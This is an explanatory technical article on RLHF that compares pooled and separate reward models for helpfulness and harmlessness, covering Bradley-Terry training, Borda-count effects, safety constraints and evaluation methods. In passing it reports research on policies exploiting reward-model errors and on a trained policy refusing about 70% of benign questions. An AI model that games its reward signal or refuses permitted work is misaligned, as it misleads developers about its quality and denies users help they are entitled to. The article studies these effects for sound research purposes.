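# Comparing separate and pooled reward models by their trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness

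## One reward model or two, and what a frontier shows

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called the reward model, to score answers. They then train the language model, called the policy, to write answers that score highly.

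Developers usually want at least two qualities in a policy: helpfulness, which means doing well what the user asked for, and harmlessness, which means not assisting or causing harm. They can train one reward model to cover both, either on the two kinds of judgement together or on a single overall preference that mixes them (the pooled design). Or they can train two reward models, one for each quality, and combine their scores only while training the policy (the separated design). Researchers who compare the designs plot the harmlessness of the trained policies against their helpfulness and look for the design whose results lie further up and to the right. How much they can conclude from such a plot depends on how the training works, what exactly they separated, and what they held equal.

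### How comparisons become a reward model

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe: a language model with a single numerical output, fitted with a loss that comes from the Bradley-Terry model of choice. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published that model in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the loss from it step by step. Suppose each response $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, gives

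$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}},$$

which is the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ applied to the lead of $i$ over $j$, $z = r_i - r_j$.

Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%.

For a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the reward model $r_\theta$ should make the annotator's actual choice probable. Training therefore minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the comparisons:

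$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big).$$

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training makes a larger correction to the model's parameters in the second case.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. This isn't a problem with a single reward model, but with separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, the two scales have no common zero. Training doesn't make their points equivalent either, so someone has to decide how many points of helpfulness should offset the loss of one point of harmlessness. One partial remedy is the cost model, a reward model for harm on which higher scores are worse. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues,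 2023) added a safe-or-unsafe label for each response to the cost model's loss, which sets zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe responses.

A pooled reward model needs no separate weighting of helpfulness against harmlessness at this stage because its score already includes one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the limits of Bradley-Terry scoring, since the score compresses every quality of a response into one number. The model must therefore weigh safety against usefulness when a response has one and lacks the other. The annotators' choices and the mix of training data determine that weighting, and usually no one writes it down.

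### How the reward model trains the policy

Policy training is a loop. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the finished response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers also subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the version that Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used at the AI company Anthropic, the total reward is

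$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{PM}} - \lambda_{\text{KL}}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{policy}_0),$$

where $r_{\text{PM}}$ is the reward model's score and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the starting model. Their $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ was only 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed under 100, so the penalty came to less than a tenth of a point. They thought it might be unnecessary.

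The distance itself matters a good deal, though. Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of this distance, measured as KL divergence. Some of that gain is spurious. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores, as one would expect if the policy had begun to exploit its errors.

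### When the more helpful answer is the more harmful one

Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and explains the legal risks, while Response B gives a complete, well-organized answer. An annotator who judges only helpfulness prefers B, and one who judges only safety prefers A. Neither is mistaken, but an annotator who must give one overall preference has to decide which consideration wins, and the label does not record the reason. Another annotator may decide the other way on a similar pair, and the reward model then has to fit both labels.

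The two judgements can also agree on a harmful request. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response recommends an intermediary. The other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests an attorney who could look for a lawful settlement. Annotators ranked the second response higher for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Under their guidelines, a refusal with an explanation is also more helpful than a bare refusal, so "helpful" in that dataset does not simply mean compliant. How often the two criteria conflict therefore depends on the prompts, the available responses, and how the guidelines define each criterion.

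### Three things that separation can mean

Researchers can start separating helpfulness from harmlessness when they collect annotations, by asking annotators which response is more helpful and, independently, which is more harmless, instead of which is better overall.

The separation can also be in the models, with two reward models, each with its own parameters, learning the two kinds of judgement, where the pooled design uses one model for both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists a halfway arrangement as a remedy for the single score, in which one network has several outputs, each scoring a different quality.

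Finally, the combination rule turns the two scores into one signal for training the policy. A weighted sum gives the policy a reward of $R - \nu C$, where $R$ is the helpfulness score, $C$ is the cost, and $\nu$ is a fixed weight. A constraint maximizes $R$ while keeping the average of $C$ below a limit. A gate counts helpfulness only when a response passes a safety threshold, and a product multiplies the two scores.

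A study may change the questions put to raters, the number of reward models, the rule for combining scores, or several of these at once. Bai and colleagues collected separate judgements but trained one reward model on the mixture, so they needed no combination rule. Dai and colleagues changed all three in one comparison and only the rule in another. If the separated design wins when all three change, the cause might be clearer labels, a second network, or a better way of balancing the scores. The changes also depend on one another, because a combination rule needs two scores, and two scores normally need two sets of labels. The cleanest test of separate models therefore gives both designs the same separately collected labels and pools them only to train the single reward model.

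### Pareto dominance and the frontier

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both helpfulness and harmlessness and better on at least one. Here are five invented policies, each scored out of 100 on both measures, where higher is better.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Which policy dominates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 55 | none |
| B | 74 | 70 | none |
| C | 60 | 84 | none |
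| D | 70 | 66 | B |
| E | 60 | 78 | C |

B dominates D because it scores higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness. C dominates E because it ties on helpfulness and scores higher on harmlessness. No policy in the table dominates A, B or C, and moving from any one of these three to another improves one score and lowers the other. Adding the two scores would be misleading here because it would rank E (138) above A (137), even though only E is dominated.

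The Pareto frontier is the set of attainable results in which neither quality can rise without the other falling. A, B and C are an estimate of it from only five attempts, so a sixth policy could change it. For example, a policy scoring 83 and 85 would dominate them all.

A training run with fixed settings yields one policy, and so one point. Suppose A came from a pooled design and C from a separated one. The pooled design might have reached C, or gone beyond it, with more harmlessness comparisons in its training data, and the separated design might have reached A with a smaller weight on harm. The two points are consistent with a shared frontier, a better frontier for either design, or two frontiers that cross, so they don't show whether either design is better.

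Dominance is more informative, but it still compares only two policies. If B came from the separated design and D from the pooled one, B was the better policy, but a different data mix might have given the pooled design scores of 75 and 72, which dominate B. Comparing the designs requires a weight sweep, which means training or sampling several policies from each at different balances between helpfulness and harmlessness, then comparing the resulting curves. The sweep is easier for the separated design, where a researcher can change $\nu$ without changing the reward models. A pooled design trained on two sets of comparisons needs a new reward model for each mix, and one trained on overall preferences may need new labels. This convenience is an advantage of separation, but it can easily lead researchers to compare a well-explored curve with a single point.

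A policy's position relative to the frontier also depends on what the axes measure. They may show reward-model scores, win rates (the share of pairwise comparisons a policy wins) or Elo ratings fitted to win rates, and a policy can be on the frontier by one measure and behind it by another. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) therefore draws both synthetic and real frontiers. For the synthetic frontiers, publicly released reward and cost models relabel the training comparisons and then score the resulting policies, so the measure matches the training target exactly. The real frontiers use scores from GPT evaluations. The synthetic frontiers fairly test how well a method optimises a known target, but provide little evidence about whether people would agree with that target.

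### What a matched comparison holds equal

In a matched comparison the designs differ only in separation. That requires equality in the following:

- Prompts and responses. Otherwise one reward model may simply have seen more informative text.
- The number and kind of labels. Two questions about each pair produce twice as many judgements as one, and a cost model may use safe-or-unsafe labels on top. A fair pooled rival gets a second overall judgement on each pair, or the separated design gets fewer pairs, and the pooled model should have access to the safety labels too.
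- Reward-model parameters and training. Dai and colleagues started both their reward model and their cost model from a network with 7 billion parameters. The pair is twice the size of a single such model, so a gain could come from capacity alone. A larger pooled model, or two pooled models with averaged scores, would test for that.
- Policy updates and KL divergence. Ji and colleagues, in their PKU-SafeRLHF experiments, list the same number of epochs, the same learning rates and the same KL coefficient for both kinds of policy training. An equal coefficient does not guarantee an equal divergence, however, because the two reward signals can pull with different force. The distance actually travelled has to be measured.
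- Tuning effort. Seven tries at the balance for one design and a single try for the other will favour the first even if the designs are equally good.
- Evaluators. The same judges should score every policy by the same instructions, and the reward model that trained a policy should not be the one to grade it.

Such controls are feasible. Bai and colleagues set one up to test a different question, whether fresh data from newer policies improves training. In their first comparison, the policy trained with fresh data also had about 20% more data and better training settings. They then trained two new policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each, one using only the original data and the other an even mix of old and new. Crowdworkers still preferred the policy trained on the mix, and neither extra data nor better settings could explain the preference.

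### The datasets that recur

Which of these conditions a study can meet depends partly on its data, and three datasets come up repeatedly.

Bai and colleagues collected the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF from different conversations. Crowdworkers either asked a model for help and chose the more helpful reply, or tried to provoke it and chose the more harmful one. Across all rounds, the dataset has about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, so separate reward models for the two objectives differ in their prompts and amount of data as well as their criterion.

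In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected comparisons of the same responses for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They gathered 361,903 comparisons for each criterion on answers to 16,851 prompts, most of them designed to elicit harm. For harmlessness, a safe response always ranked above an unsafe one. Annotators agreed with one another only about 62% of the time on helpfulness and 61% on harmlessness, compared with 82% on the simpler question of whether a response was safe.

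PKU-SafeRLHF, from an overlapping team at Peking University, has 44,600 prompts and 166,800 preference annotations. Its response pairs have separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness as well as a single overall judgement, so researchers can train separate and pooled reward models on the same text. Annotators were given labels and analyses from GPT-4, which made their judgements more consistent but less purely human.

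## What theory says separation can change

The mathematics of training limits what separation can achieve. It determines how a pooled reward model ranks responses when the model's input omits the objective behind each label. Under ideal conditions, a safety constraint and a suitable fixed weight lead to the same policy.

### How a pooled reward model ranks responses

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In HH-RLHF, the hidden context is whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. A reward model trained on both kinds of comparison together receives only the two responses and which one the annotator preferred.

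Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of labels, whatever their objective, that prefer response $a$ to response $b$. The Borda count of $a$ is its average share of wins over the set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible responses, where a response's comparison with itself counts as half a win:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b).$$

The Borda count ($\mathrm{BC}$) is named after an 18th-century voting rule associated with Jean-Charles de Borda. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss scores $a$ above $b$ exactly when $\mathrm{BC}(a) > \mathrm{BC}(b)$. They assume unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any response any score.

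The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score $r(a)$ is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c).$$

The wins that the model predicts for $a$ therefore add up to the wins $a$ has in the data. Raising $r(a)$ raises every term on the left, so a response with more wins must have a higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a minimum exists. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof without the penalty. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the identity to Ernst Zermelo, who assumed that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The newer proof uses only the win shares, so it also covers labels that mix two objectives.

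Borda count and a weighted sum disagree in the following example. A user asks for something dangerous, and there are three possible responses, with invented utilities for each objective.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Equal-weight average | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear instructions with a warning | 8 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.67 |
| B: refusal with an explanation | 3 | 10 | 6.5 | 0.50 |
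| C: muddled instructions, no warning | 6 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.33 |

Half the labels are for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and the annotators make no mistakes. A and B split their comparisons with each other evenly, since each wins on one objective. A beats C on both objectives, while B beats C only on harmlessness. A therefore comes first by Borda count, although the weighted sum puts B two points ahead. The fitted reward scores are about 0.76 for A, 0 for B and −0.76 for C, so the model predicts that A beats B 68% of the time, although the labels split 50–50. As *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out, weakening the KL penalty moves all of the policy's probability to the Borda winner, which here is A, the dangerous answer.

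That result depends on C being in the comparison set. If C is replaced by a curt refusal with a helpfulness of 1 and a harmlessness of 9, B beats the refusal on both objectives and A beats it on only one. B then comes first, even though A and B haven't changed. A developer who pools labels therefore partly sets the trade-off by choosing which responses to compare, probably without intending to.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda count is its percentile among the responses, averaged over the hidden contexts. B's nine-point lead over A on harmlessness therefore had little effect, because it counted as only one place in the ranking. They don't think this is always a fault, since giving full weight to extreme utilities can also be dangerous when those utilities belong to a few people with extreme preferences.

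Annotators do make mistakes, and they make more of them on close pairs, so the labels carry some information about the size of each gap. If both kinds of label follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the Borda counts in the example become 0.60, 0.51 and 0.39, and A still wins. *Distortion of AI Alignment* bounds the possible loss. For utilities between 0 and 1 and choices that follow them with sharpness $s$, the best response's average utility is at most

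$$\left(\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}\right)^2$$

times that of the Borda winner. This is 1.17 for $s=1$ and about 25 for $s=10$, so noisier choices allow less damage.

Borda count and average utility agree in some cases, such as when the hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every response's utility. Helpfulness and harmlessness labels on a dangerous request badly violate this condition, because switching from one objective to the other lowers A's utility and raises B's. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, no deterministic algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context.

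Recording the objective removes that obstacle, but one network with an output for each objective would be enough, without a second reward model. In HH-RLHF, the prompt already contains much of the missing information, because the harmlessness comparisons come from conversations in which people tried to provoke the model. The theorem matters more when both kinds of label cover the same prompts. Still, Siththaranjan and colleagues found signs of the problem in HH-RLHF when they scored responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into harmful answers.

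Separation also doesn't guarantee the right weighted sum. If annotators never err, harmlessness comparisons show that B beats A and A beats C, but not that the first gap is nine times the second. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the error rate does reveal the size of a gap, but at a gap of nine points an annotator would choose the worse response only about once in 8,000 comparisons, so few datasets could measure it.

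Borda count also results from the standard loss, so a pooled design could avoid it by changing the loss. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work by Hollender and Kraiczy in which a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss enforces Pareto optimality (if everyone prefers one response to another, it ranks higher) and consistency with pairwise majorities.

### Why a weighted sum needs only one reward

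Suppose two reward models have learned helpfulness, $R$, and cost, $C$, perfectly. Their weighted sum, $S = R - \lambda C$ (papers on constrained training usually write the weight as $\lambda$ instead of $\nu$), is one number for each prompt and response. If the weight is fixed, a single reward model that produced $S$ directly would give exactly the same training signal, so using two models adds no expressive power. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, grants this point while arguing for a separate model for each of about a dozen principles, such as factuality and toxicity.

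In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) made the conversion in practice. They computed the weighted sum for pairs of responses and drew one synthetic preference per pair from the Bradley-Terry model. They then trained the policy on those preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without using a reward model during training, and found that one label per pair was enough to convey the combined reward.

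The advantages of a second model must therefore be practical, and the clearest is easier estimation. With Bradley-Terry noise in the example above, A beats B in 49.7% of the pooled labels, which is hard to distinguish from chance. A beats B in 99.3% of the helpfulness labels, and B beats A in an even larger share of the harmlessness labels. Pooling almost cancels these two strong signals. This argument is weaker against a pooled design that uses overall preferences, because annotators who all weighed the objectives alike would also give consistent labels.

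Huang and colleagues also show how errors in two separate models affect the policy. Under their conditions, an error of size $\varepsilon_r$ in the helpfulness model lowers the policy's objective by at most an amount proportional to $\varepsilon_r$. An error of size $\varepsilon_g$ in the safety model can make the policy miss the safety target by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon_g$. A developer can use these results to decide which model needs more data.

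The adjustable weights that make sweeps easier can also correct for a flaw in the data. Williams fitted weights to human preferences by logistic regression, and the reward model trained to penalise sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) received a negative weight, meaning that the preferred responses tended to be more sycophantic. A developer who disliked this could set the weight to zero or make it positive without collecting new labels.

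The remaining advantage of separate reward models is that their scores can be combined non-linearly. Williams lists several such rules, including the lowest score, a low quantile and the geometric mean. Each rule still gives a response a single number, so one model could learn it from labels made by the same rule. With two scores, a developer can apply the rule directly and change it without training a new reward model.

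### Why a constraint amounts to a fixed weight

Dai and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during training, raising it when the policy's average cost is above a limit and lowering it when the cost is below. In the ideal problem, this is no more powerful than using a weight chosen in advance.

For a fixed $\lambda$ and a single prompt, the policy $\pi$ should maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(y) - \lambda C(y)\big] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

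where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Define a candidate policy

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\exp\left(\frac{R(y) - \lambda C(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for $R - \lambda C$ and substituting the result into $J$ gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda).$$

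The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\lambda$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the unique best policy for that weight.

Next, drop the cost from the objective and require instead that the average cost be at most zero. Suppose that some $\lambda^* \geq 0$ gives $\pi_{\lambda^*}$, or $\pi^*$ for short, an average cost of exactly zero. Then every policy $\pi$ that meets the requirement satisfies

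$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)
&\leq \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R - \lambda^* C] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \\
&\leq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R - \lambda^* C] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first step holds because $\pi$ has an average cost of at most zero, the second because $\pi^*$ is best for the weight $\lambda^*$, and the last because $\pi^*$ has an average cost of zero. The best constrained policy is therefore the best policy for one fixed weight. The same argument works when we average over many prompts, with one $\lambda^*$ for all of them.

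Huang and colleagues prove the general version, assuming that at least one policy stays strictly within the limit. $\lambda^*$ is zero if the policy trained on helpfulness alone already meets the limit. They find $\lambda^*$ before training the policy by minimising a convex function computed from the scores of sampled responses. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the same duality between the constraint and the weight.

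To illustrate the equivalence, suppose the starting policy gives three responses with equal probability. Their rewards are 0, 2 and 4, their costs are −1, −0.5 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1. The formula then gives them probabilities in the ratio $e^{\lambda} : e^{2+0.5\lambda} : e^{4-2\lambda}$.

| $\lambda$ | Probabilities of the three responses | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6%, 11.7%, 86.7% | 3.70 | 1.66 |
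| 0.5 | 5.3%, 30.4%, 64.3% | 3.18 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 12.2%, 54.7%, 33.1% | 2.42 | 0.27 |
| 1.2 | 15.3%, 61.9%, 22.8% | 2.15 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 25.9%, 70.5%, 3.5% | 1.55 | −0.54 |

The average cost reaches zero just below $\lambda = 1.2$, with an average reward between 2.15 and 2.16. An adaptive multiplier that converges will settle at that weight and give that policy. The developer then doesn't have to search for the weight, which is useful when every trial means training a language model. But the adaptive multiplier can't go beyond the fixed-weight frontier, because the inequality covers every policy that meets the limit, however it was trained.

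### Where a measured gap can come from

If an adaptive multiplier beats fixed weights in an experiment, the cause must be something the ideal problem leaves out. One possible cause is that the fixed weights were too widely spaced. Dai and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. In the example above, that grid would miss the best weight, because a weight of 1 breaks the cost limit and a weight of 2 satisfies it with room to spare but lowers reward by about 0.6 points. A straight line between those two results passes through a reward of 2.13 at zero cost, slightly below the true frontier. The adaptive policy would therefore appear to beat the fixed weights, even though a fixed weight of 1.195 gives the same policy. Real experiments have different reward scales, but any widely spaced grid carries this risk.

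The KL penalty can also create a gap, because plots of reward against cost usually leave it out. In the example, halving $\beta$ while keeping $\lambda$ at 2 raises the average reward from 1.55 to 1.77 and slightly lowers the average cost, from −0.54 to −0.55. The new policy dominates the old one on the plot, but only because it has moved further from the starting policy (a divergence of 0.72 against 0.38).

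Safe RLHF (Dai et al.) puts half of the KL penalty into the reward and half into the cost, then divides the combined objective by $1 + \lambda$. Relative to $R - \lambda C$, the penalty therefore has strength $(1+\lambda)\beta/2$, which equals $\beta$ when $\lambda$ is 1 and $2\beta$ when $\lambda$ is 3. An adaptive multiplier thus changes the pull towards the starting policy as well as the balance between objectives. A fixed-weight run with an ordinary penalty of $\beta$ has the same relative penalty only at $\lambda = 1$.

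Evaluators are another possible cause. The result applies only to the $R$ and $C$ used in training, so an adaptive policy and a fixed-weight policy with identical training scores can still receive different win rates from a human or model judge. Grading with $R$ and $C$ also biases the comparison with a pooled design in favor of separate models. At equal KL penalty, the best fixed-weight policy is by construction optimal under that grading, so a pooled policy trained on some other reward can at most tie.

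Huang and colleagues provide some evidence that fixed weights work well in practice. They started from the same 7-billion-parameter model as Dai and colleagues and used the reward and cost models from that work. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, their fixed-weight policies had the best trade-off of the methods they tested, including the published Safe RLHF policy. However, they trained with a DPO-style loss, while Dai and colleagues used PPO, and they compared a range of fixed-weight policies with only one adaptive policy. The result is evidence against needing adaptation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation.

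### What changes outside the ideal problem

The proof assumes that the policy can assign any probability to any response. A neural network can't do that, and its set of attainable results may not be convex. Suppose, ignoring the KL penalty, that a network could produce only three policies: P with average reward 4 and cost 2, Q with 1.5 and 0, and T with 1 and −1. Q is the best one that meets a cost limit of zero, but no fixed weight $\lambda$ on cost selects it, since P scores higher for every $\lambda$ below 1.25 and T for every $\lambda$ above 0.5. An unrestricted policy could mix P and T to get a reward of 2 at zero cost, which beats Q. An adaptive multiplier wouldn't reliably find Q either, because it also trains the policy on a weighted sum at each step and could swing between P and T.

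*ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which applies constrained training to models that write database queries, gives an upper bound on the resulting difference between the constrained and weighted problems. The bound shrinks as the network gets better at approximating an arbitrary policy, and the difference vanishes if the approximation is perfect. The difference may be small for large language models. Huang and colleagues used 128 sampled responses to each of 1,000 prompts to predict how much safer each of their policies would become, and the trained policies came close to the predictions.

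Exact optimisation is a stronger assumption. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a simple problem in which one variable is updated to increase a function and another to decrease it, much as the policy and the multiplier are. Simultaneous updates circle the solution and drift outwards. With a step size of 0.1 and a unit coefficient, the distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step, or twelvefold over 500 steps. In the real problem, the KL penalty adds curvature on the policy's side that this example lacks, but Li and colleagues find that the usual guarantees still cover only the average over training, while developers deploy the last policy. Their remedy corrects each update with a prediction of the next gradient. *Alignment of large language models with constrained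 learning* (2025) likewise reports that methods that update the policy and multiplier together often fail to converge. Adapting the multiplier can therefore make the final policy worse than a fixed weight would. It might also help in a run that stops early, but the theory doesn't guarantee that.

Finally, the equivalence depends on constraining the average cost. Dai and colleagues first required every response to have a cost of at most zero, then constrained the average instead because reinforcement learning could not readily guarantee that each response was safe. In the three-response example, the policy that just meets the average limit still gives the harmful response about 23% of the time, because the safer responses offset its cost. A gate that rules out this response leaves the other two, with an average reward of 1.76 and an average cost of −0.56. The fixed weight of 2 with the halved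 KL penalty gives almost the same averages but still produces the harmful response about once in 460 answers. The gate's advantage would appear in a count of harmful answers but would be practically invisible in a plot of averages.

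## How helpfulness and harmlessness are scored

A comparison's outcome also depends on how researchers score the answers. They use reward and cost models, language model judges, human raters, and benchmarks that count refusals of harmless requests. These evaluators often disagree. In one experiment described below, one evaluator's scores put a training method ahead on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another evaluator's results showed that its policies refused about 70% of harmless questions.

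### Reward and cost models as scorers

The cheapest way to score a policy is to use reward models the researchers already have, since this needs no new labels. The policy answers a set of test prompts, the helpfulness and cost models score every answer, and the average scores are the policy's coordinates on the plot. These scores can also show differences too small for a yes-or-no judgement to detect. However, a reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant that can differ between prompts, so averages are comparable only when the policies answer the same prompts.

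A bigger problem is that a reward model can't be used to find its own errors when scoring a policy that has learned to exploit them. Suppose that an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers, as a simple stand-in for training, raises the average score by 2.5 points, of which only 1.25 are quality. With a second scorer whose errors are independent of the first's, the average measured gain would be the true 1.25. If the two scorers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would be 1.87.

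A policy and the model that scores it are likely to make correlated errors when both learned from the same dataset, because both pick up the habits of its annotators. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, trained policies on PKU-SafeRLHF and scored them with reward and cost models trained on the same dataset. The test prompts were new, but the scores still depended on the same annotators and guidelines as the training data. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead*, used BeaverTails both to train for harmlessness and to test it, and graded the answers with the moderation model released with that dataset.

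Such scores can miss a model's tendency to refuse benign questions, as Liang and colleagues' own results show. Their method trains separate models on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using either DPO or PPO, then adds the resulting parameter changes to a base model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the PPO version scored 2.47 for helpfulness against 2.00 for the DPO version, and 5.93 against 3.25 for harmlessness. But the PPO version refused 70% of benign factual questions, as judged by GPT-4o, while the DPO version refused 10%. The pattern was the same on Llama-3.2-3B, with refusal rates of 71% and 16%.

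The usual remedy is a held-out scorer, trained on comparisons that the training reward model never saw. Bai and colleagues, for example, split their data into halves. Such a scorer detects a policy that exploits one model's accidental errors, but not one that exploits a bias shared by all the annotators. A scorer from another team, with different prompts and annotators, is a harder test, but it may define helpfulness differently, so a policy can lose points for following its own training data faithfully. Comparing pooled and separate designs requires a scorer independent of both.

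### Model judges

A model judge needs no training on preference data. Researchers describe the criterion in a prompt and ask the judge to score an answer or choose the better of two. They pay for each judgement, but they can change the criterion by editing the prompt. The results therefore depend on the exact instructions.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, told their judge, GPT-5.1, to consider both helpfulness and harmlessness but to prioritise harmlessness. They trained policies at several weights and compared each with policies from two rival methods. On the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B model, with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, their method won 55% of comparisons with one rival and 64% with the other. With a weight of 0.2, it won 48% and 46%. They attribute the lower win rates to the judge's instructions. They say that when training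 emphasised harmlessness, their policies were slightly less harmless than the rivals' but much more helpful, and the judge gave the extra helpfulness less credit. Because the instructions fix how the judge trades one quality for the other, its win rates can't show which method has the better frontier. Asking the judge about helpfulness and harmlessness in two different questions would give a separate score for each.

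When Liang and colleagues had people rank answers from four methods, GPT-4o agreed with the human raters more on harmlessness than on helpfulness. On harmlessness, it put the methods in the same order as the raters for two of the three base models. On helpfulness, the raters ranked BFPO, a DPO-based method, second, whereas GPT-4o ranked it third on one base model and last on the other two.

Agreement between judges is easier to find but less reassuring, because two judges can share the same mistakes. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) scored 121 language models on 46 tests of safety, security and privacy. They repeated the scoring with a second general-purpose judge, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.985. But a correlation can't rule out a constant difference between judges, because it would still be perfect if one judge gave every model ten points more.

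An answer's wording can also affect its score. In Liang and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Perspective API, an automatic detector of toxic language, ranked the methods' harmlessness in nearly the reverse order of the other evaluators. It gave the highest toxicity scores to the two methods that GPT-4o and the cost model rated most harmless, possibly because such detectors respond to vocabulary. A refusal that names the offence may contain more toxic language than a polite set of instructions for fraud.

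Refusals are particularly hard to score because many safe answers neither comply nor plainly refuse. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) compared prompting methods on 100 unsafe requests, using a small GPT-5.4 model to classify the answers. It reports that Anthropic's models had low refusal rates because they directed users to support services, which the classifier recorded as engaging with the request, although the answers did not help with anything harmful. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) instead instructs GPT-4o to count a polite explanation that redirects the user as a refusal. The same answer could therefore lower a policy's harmlessness score under the first rule and raise its over-refusal rate under the second.

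A safety classifier can't replace a refusal classifier either. Llama Guard 3, which labels content as safe or unsafe, should label a refusal to answer a harmless question as safe, because the refusal contains nothing harmful. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) confirms that using Llama Guard 3 to detect refusals usually understates over-refusal in fine-tuned models. The paper's alternative is to search for standard refusal phrases, which works poorly on base models that don't use them.

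### Human raters

Human judgement is the usual standard for checking the other evaluators, but its reliability depends on the question. The BeaverTails annotators agreed more often on whether an answer was safe than on which answer was more helpful. Agreement is higher still when the question is narrow and the rules are detailed. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) sorted answers into compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, and the annotators agreed on 94% to 98% of them, depending on which model wrote them.

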